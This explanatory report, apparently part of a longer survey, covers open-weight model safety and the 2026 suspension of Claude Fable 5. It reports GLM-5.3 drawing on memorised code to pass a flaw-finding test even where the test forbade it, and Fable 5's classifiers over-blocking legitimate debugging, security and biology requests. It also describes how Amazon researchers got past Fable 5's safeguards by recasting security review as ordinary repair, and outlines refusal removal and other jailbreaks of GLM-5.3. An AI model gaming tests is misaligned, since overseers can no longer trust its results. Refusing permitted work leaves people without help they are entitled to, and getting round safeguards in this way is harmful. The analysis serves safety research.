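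OpenAI had also tried filtering, reusing filters from GPT-4o to roughly halve the amount of biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half of a very large collection may teach a model most of what the whole would have. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, accepting that they would lose harmless documents too.

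### What remains unsolved, and what developers report

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in five areas. The 22 authors include Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 case for restricting the most capable models, and Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the 2024 case for openness. The group also reviewed the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different developer, to see which safety methods the developers said they had used. The counts are from October 2025.

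| Area | Unsolved problems | Developers reporting it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | which harms filtering prevents; how to filter many languages, images and larger collections; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | how to make forgetting last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop it using dangerous material it is given | 0 |
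| Testing altered copies | how to standardise tests; which alterations reveal the worst case; which attacks and defences to try first; how to test thousands of models | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Releasing in stages | whether outsiders could rebuild parts that the developer withholds; how to reduce delays; whether special hardware or encryption is practical | 0 |
| Tracing copies | how to mark weights so that the mark survives changes; how to work out which model a copy came from; how to prove what a model learned from | 0 |

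A developer may use a method without reporting it, so these are minimum figures. The six are also less impressive than they look, because two of the developers wrote only one to three sentences about their data, and some of the others described later stages of training, where filtering may do less to prevent tampering. Z.AI later released GLM-5.3 in stages, in August 2026.

Image and video generators had even less documentation of their safeguards. Of six that people commonly use to make deepfakes, only two had documentation that mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none had documentation of the other four methods. Yet these models have the best-documented harm, and altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

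The reason may be partly commercial. Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to pay for safeguards that don't make a model more attractive to customers and that a determined person can eventually remove. There may also be few safeguards worth adopting yet. For example, the *TamperBench* results give developers good reason not to use TAR.

### Whether open weights made this research possible

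People who favour open release reply that nobody could have found these weaknesses, or worked on remedies, without open weights. Rambhatla made a similar argument when her team's results came out, calling open-weight models essential to research and accountability. The argument is clearly right for *TamperBench*, because the team altered models from three companies thousands of times without needing anyone's permission, and other researchers can check the results on the same files.

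The argument is weaker for the defences. Tamper resistance mainly addresses a problem that publishing weights creates, although it could also help a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, so it did not need public weights. *Deep Ignorance* depended less on published weights than on open training data, published model designs and enough computing power to train new models. The team used an open model to build its list of key terms, but a closed one could probably have done that too.

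There is also little evidence that defences developed on open models have made closed products safer. In the clearest transfer between the two, OpenAI reused filters from the closed GPT-4o for the open gpt-oss, with no obvious effect. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they filter harmful material from training data, but they said so around the same time as *Deep Ignorance* appeared and gave too little detail to show whether they borrowed from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed service could use their filtering method to keep dangerous biology out of the model, then supply it from a separate database only to vetted users. This would turn the main weakness of filtering into an advantage, but it requires control over who gets the database.

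Open weights have helped people find flaws, and this has benefited closed products more than open models. For example, Carlini's team practised on open models before OpenAI and Google changed their services, and users of those services benefited without installing anything. People who had downloaded open models could benefit from *TamperBench* only if a developer used its results in a later release and they switched to it.

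## June 2026: Claude Fable 5 suspended after an outside report

In June 2026, a single outside report led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, a closed model, for all users worldwide. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, which used classifiers to screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

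Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic said it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

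On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration about a way its researchers had found to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), drawing on several media accounts, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter personally.

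Amazon was an unusual source for such a warning. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power, sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Glasswing. It stood to lose money from a shutdown, so a simple commercial motive seems unlikely. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

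The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Officials told reporters that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to act before using export controls as a last resort. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access ended at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

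Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" from the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

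### What the researchers found

Amazon did not discuss its findings publicly, so the best accounts come from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer whom Anthropic asked to review the report. She told a journalist that Anthropic was not paying her, according to Willison (2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

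The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused an explicit request for a security review but repaired the code when they presented the job as ordinary programming. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and knowing where the flaws are would also help an attacker. The researchers then did several more steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

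Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described a small number of minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anyone could therefore have got help with these tasks from a model they could download.

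This is good evidence that the demonstration itself added little danger. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves. We can learn little from these easy cases about whether the technique would work in harder ones. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its classifiers, and it was unclear whether the technique could reach them.

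The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed a test of whether the Amazon technique gave attackers something new. Testers would take real, unrepaired code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would attack the code using Fable 5 and the technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. Better results with Fable 5 would show that the technique did give attackers something new. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither the company nor the government appears to have published such a test.

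### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic said that in the other cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company also said that researchers at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

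When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. The repair therefore keeps people from using Fable 5 in this way, but it probably does little to hinder an attacker who wanted the results in the report.

Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that Anthropic believed were harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and it had set a wider one for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a classifier gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and 90 of those score above 50 while the other ten score between 30 and 50. If the classifier blocks only requests that score above 50, it misses ten harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 30 catches those ten, but it also blocks perhaps 400 harmless requests that score between 30 and 50.

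The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a change of wording lowers any score by 15 points. A routine repair job that scored 35 now scores 20 and gets through, but a ransomware request that scored 80 still scores 65, so the classifier blocks it. Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had unlocked something like the repair job, a task that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution.

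Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong that Anthropic couldn't block the technique, but outside evidence supports her second prediction. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran the same software engineering test before the June launch and after the model's return. It published the first results in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

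| Type of task | June launch | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Building and connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |

Mercor attributed the drop to the added safeguards, which passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Almost all of the drop was in debugging, which resembles the work in Amazon's report. Fable 5 still ranked first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8, and its results on other professional tasks hardly changed.

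Rentier Digital's *I Paid Premium Price for the Best AI Model on the Market* reported that the classifiers had diverted 69% of the 42 requests one developer logged over four days. Those requests came from a single person and included a security audit and work on a login system, which classifiers are especially likely to flag. *Fable's Return and Fallout* described complaints from other users that the model would not answer basic biology questions.

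Anthropic later relaxed the filters. On 7 August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. In September, Anthropic introduced new models and safeguards that could reduce cybersecurity interruptions by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Much of the inconvenience in July was unnecessary if the looser filters still stop the Amazon technique, but if they don't, Anthropic has partly undone its fix.

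### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious the finding was. Software security has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that Anthropic modelled it on the software system.

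The table applies its four criteria to the Amazon technique. The judgements in the last column are based on the public accounts and are not official scores.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond their existing tools | None shown, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Several flaws, but only one kind of task |
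| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort | A simple request, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain or guess it | Very easy, and soon public |

In a fuller version in July, Anthropic added the four scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. A finding with no capability gain is rated level 0 whatever its other scores, so on Anthropic's evidence, the report that led to Fable 5's suspension would have been rated informational.

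That result depends entirely on the first criterion. If the technique could have uncovered flaws that no other model finds, its simplicity and wide publicity would have counted heavily against it. Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale just after a damaging dispute in which it had called the finding minor, so it had an interest in a formula that supported that view. Amazon helped draft the scale, which is some reassurance.

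Capability gain applies the idea of marginal risk to a jailbreak instead of a release, so the score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that month would have rated as serious, because in the example no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Scores will also fall as open-weight models improve, even if the developer of the closed model repairs nothing. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but falling scores would not mean that attackers had become less capable.

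Under the July version, the classifiers should also always block work such as writing ransomware and, for now, tasks that both professionals and criminals do, such as developing exploits. They should allow debugging and fixing simple or already identified flaws. Finding flaws that other models can also find falls in between, and Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of those requests. By these rules, much of what Amazon's researchers obtained was help that Anthropic wanted to allow or considered low-risk.

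Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks that let people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. It said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and would start on countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

### Whether the report made Fable 5 safer

The case meets the first three conditions for an improvement. Researchers outside Anthropic found a way past a safeguard, although they worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest business partners. Anthropic learned of it, though Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted the company. Anthropic has stated that it built the new classifier to block what the report described, so the link between the research and the change is clearer than in most other cases. The government had kept the product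 off the market until then, which gave Anthropic an exceptionally strong reason to act.

The fourth condition, that a later measurement shows less failure or less harm, is only partly met. The figure of over 99% shows less failure, but it covers one technique and comes from the developer. CAISI's tests add some outside support, though the public has only Anthropic's summary of them. Nobody has measured whether attacks decreased.

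Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If so, blocking it can't have prevented much harm, and it made the model less useful to people who repair software. Blocking it did more good if the technique was dangerous, but then the company was wrong to call the finding minor. The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of the technique, so the report probably did little to make anyone safer, though it did change the product.

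### Whether the order was justified

White House AI adviser David Sacks gave the administration's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards separating a consumer product from what amounted to a cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks found the refusal hard to reconcile with the company's own warnings about Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

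Lutnick's letter gave the broader reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn. Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already gained access, but it was unclear what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

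There is a reasonable argument for suspending the model before all the facts were known. Officials had a new report about a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the company that profited from the model was telling them not to worry. They could lift a suspension within weeks, as they did, but could not undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

Critics thought the response was far out of proportion. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the administration that issued the order, called it "simply cartoonish". Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers could hardly release any, since every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. About 100 security professionals, including staff at Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding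 and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that defenders were losing their best tools.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. According to Kahn, an unnamed source also told Axios that Anthropic had inflamed matters by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute.

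The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department used a power from a 2018 law for the first time, and export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not normally cover remote access to a model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. That evaluation is not public. Anthropic says CAISI thought highly even of the original safeguards.

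On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger case. Demanding a quick investigation was reasonable, and perhaps a short pause for Fable 5 was too. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately offered with fewer safeguards to vetted defenders. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. The order also barred foreign nationals, which shut out AISI, one of the most effective outside testers of Anthropic's safeguards. An unpublished finding about Chinese access could change this judgement.

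The severity of a flaw did not determine how people responded to it. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI about chemical weapon instructions had received only an automated reply. Amazon reported a much narrower problem, but its chief executive could call the White House.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the Fable 5 order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. The administration had signed a separate order on 2 June inviting developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release. That scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June.

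### What the government could not switch off

The government could stop Fable 5 within hours because every copy ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. It could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7, which in Anthropic's tests found the same flaws. Anyone who had downloaded that model could keep using it, and an American export order would not have applied to the Chinese company that made it.

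People who favour closed models can point out that this control worked as they say it should, since the model went offline after a flaw came to light and came back with a new filter. But the same control let one government cut off hospitals, companies and researchers in other countries without notice. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. Open-weight models became more attractive to people who worried about losing access.

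Moussouris argued that controls on closed American models would not hold back attackers, because foreign and open-weight models would match many of Fable 5's abilities within months. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris wrote that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers, some of whom train their models on the output of American ones, but had not slowed them down. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had asked Lutnick on 18 June whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability, and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard.

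## July to December 2026: the dispute over open-weight models and cyberattacks

Moussouris had forecast that open-weight models would match many of Fable 5's abilities within months. From July 2026, British and American government institutes found that the best open models were a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and that the open models' safeguards did little to stop them from helping with attacks. People disagreed mainly about how much damage this would cause and what governments should do about it.

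### How far behind open models are

The UK's AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding a closed model that does about as well as the open one and counting the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest normally require more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

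The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new.

AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones overall, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the gap for V4-Pro, which was further behind on the network test. The 2025 figures came from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much the gap narrowed. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it estimated.

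The open models were much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A low price helps an attacker who wants to attack many targets, even if a better model would do more damage to each one.

The American institute, CAISI, also found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The agreement is fairly strong evidence, because the two institutes used largely different tests. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers, so they didn't depend on Z.ai for access and could check the company's claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a programming test that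 CAISI had written.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on the wording of a request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, because those tasks didn't state a malicious purpose. Security professionals do the same work, which makes it hard to train a model to refuse only criminals.

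A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview but scored only 21% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. The test presents models with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage of an attack they complete.

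In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had announced on 16 July and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. Their assessment came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

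Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, someone who tried twenty times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, and the simulated network had no defenders who might notice the failed attempts. The institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access.

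### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

AISI cautioned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the advances of April. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

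KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces figures from Z.ai's own description of the model, in which the company said the model's hacking abilities had developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both at turning flaws into attacks, though it had improved far more at this than at finding flaws.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
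|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21% and 24% | CAISI; UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57% | CAISI |

Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 is probably about right. The company had a commercial reason to advertise a high score, since it had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January and planned a second listing in Shanghai, but its figure for GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, almost exactly what the two institutes found.

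Before the launch, Z.ai had also tested the model on real software with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 were medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners then evaluated the model during the two-week delay.

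The count of flaws shows how capable the model was, but not whether its safeguards worked. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training stays with the model when people download its weights, and they can remove it.

A delay can still help if software makers use it to repair the flaws, but two weeks is a short time for that. The median repair among the Zero Day Initiative's advisories took at least 96 days, so many of the flaws GLM-5.3 found were probably still unrepaired when Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

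A researcher at Concordia AI said in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia has an interest in the matter, since its staff worked with Z.ai's on a framework for managing the risks of open models. But the delay set a precedent that other developers could follow, whatever it achieved in this case.

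### Anthropic's study

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that, like Mythos Preview, the model could build complete attacks without human help, and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards".

*GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) summarises the main results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. With so few successes, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was a real advance over both.

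These tests used known flaws. In a more realistic trial, an expert spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 over a single day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

Fasano and colleagues also tried three simple ways around the model's safeguards, which worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. The last required a copy of the model with its refusals removed. Making that copy took about 2,200 hours of processor time, which cost roughly $4,400, and hardly reduced the model's abilities. That is far more than the $2.50 it had cost to alter Llama 3 two years earlier, but most attackers wouldn't have to pay it, because other people had published altered copies within days of the newer model's release.

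The safeguard tests were simulations in which the code the model wrote never ran, as The Decoder pointed out. They measured how willing GLM-5.3 was to help with attacks that might have failed if carried out. Anthropic reported that none of the three methods worked on Claude with its safeguards on. This result partly reflects Claude's closed release, because outsiders can't remove the refusals from a copy of Claude without its weights. Claude's safeguards may still be breakable, since AISI has repeatedly found ways around the best-defended closed models.

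Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it could gain if customers or governments came to see free Chinese models as dangerous. The study also supported Anthropic's decision in April to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders, and anyone with enough computing power could download the model and repeat the tests.

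### What other testers found

Several groups did test GLM-5.3 themselves. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. According to Blanco, CAISI judged the model the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a somewhat larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined the results of several tests into one index.

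| Tester | Open model | Basis of comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | attack on a simulated network | almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several tests combined | about 4 |
| CAISI, according to Blanco | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's assessment | about 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | index of several tests | 6 to 7 |

The estimates differ partly because the testers chose different tasks, and there is no correct way to combine them. None suggests that open models had caught up or were years behind.

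Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports Z.ai's own figures, which had also more than doubled.

Epoch AI repeated the browser attack, the most alarming part of Anthropic's study. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Since Epoch AI doesn't sell a competing model, its result is better evidence than Anthropic's that GLM-5.3 can do this.

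Some of GLM-5.3's test scores may still depend partly on memory. In October, Irregular, the security company whose tests had reached real systems in the summer, reported evidence of this. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. It kept doing so in a separate test that explicitly prohibited it.

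Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better than its rivals. But it means tests on public code can exaggerate how well any model would do on code it has never seen. ExploitBench could have a similar problem because the software flaws it uses are public.

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. AI developers pay Irregular to test their models, but here it used the published weights and reported both the successes and the problems with interpreting them.

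GLM-5.3 refused none of the thirteen tasks. This result and CAISI's earlier one for GLM-5.2 suggest that an attacker often wouldn't need Anthropic's methods, because leaving the malicious purpose out of a request may be enough. Nobody appears to have reproduced Anthropic's exact figures of 64% to 100%, but independent results support its broader conclusion that the safeguards were weak.

### Whether attacks followed

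The tests did not show how many more attacks would happen. On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who had argued for publishing weights since at least 2023, wrote that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3 there was little public evidence of any change. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. Attacks would have increased, but he expected an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. According to Blanco, Lambert added that most documented attacks using AI had involved closed models.

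Lambert was right to treat the warnings as predictions that could be wrong. Anthropic had said in April that the consequences could be "severe" for economies and national security, and one podcast host had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Nothing of the kind had happened by early October.

But five weeks is a short time, and public reports would miss many attacks. Victims often keep quiet, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used, especially if it was an open model, because no company has a record of the requests. Closed models therefore account for a larger share of known attacks partly because their developers can watch for misuse and report it.

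Less than three weeks later, a rush of serious software flaws became public, including two in the web programming language PHP. People began calling the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe.

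Black October is weak evidence against open models in particular. The researchers who reported the PHP flaws found them with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Lambert also used Epoch AI's Firefox attack to show that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. An attacker would still need to set up a website and get people to visit it before Firefox's developer repaired the flaw.

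On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre provided better evidence about actual attacks. CyberScoop reported that the centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The attacks used existing methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

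The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having contributed, but doesn't show how much. Tools for automating attacks were also improving, and some attackers apparently used resold accounts instead of downloaded weights. A model such as V4-Pro, which could do simple tasks for 28 cents each in AISI's tests, may have been more useful to these attackers than the most capable model.

So far, the centre's findings fit Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than the warnings of disaster, but they contradict his October remark that little had changed. They also weaken the conclusion that CAISI and AISI's months of lead time are enough for defenders to prepare, since many organisations hadn't adopted the basic precautions that would have stopped these attacks.

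### When closed models refuse defenders

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. Z.ai was launching an open model and stood to benefit from this argument, but defenders do have trouble with the safeguards on closed models.

Hugging Face reportedly had this problem in July 2026, when closed models refused to help with its defence and it turned to an open one. Hugging Face has an interest in showing that open models are useful, and one case can't establish how often defenders run into refusals. But Mercor's tests had already shown that Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 interfered with legitimate work.

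Anthropic and OpenAI offer their most capable hacking models to organisations that register with them. This could solve the problem for a bank or large software company that signs up in advance. It is less useful to a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project, or to an organisation that first needs such a model during an attack. With an open model, defenders can also keep sensitive records of a break-in on their own computers.

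Attackers get the same advantages as defenders, so the balance depends on who uses them better. The low marginal risk of cyberattacks that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 depended on defenders having such tools and investing in their use. GLM-5.3 gives defenders access to the tools, but the British centre's report suggests that many of them had not made the investment.

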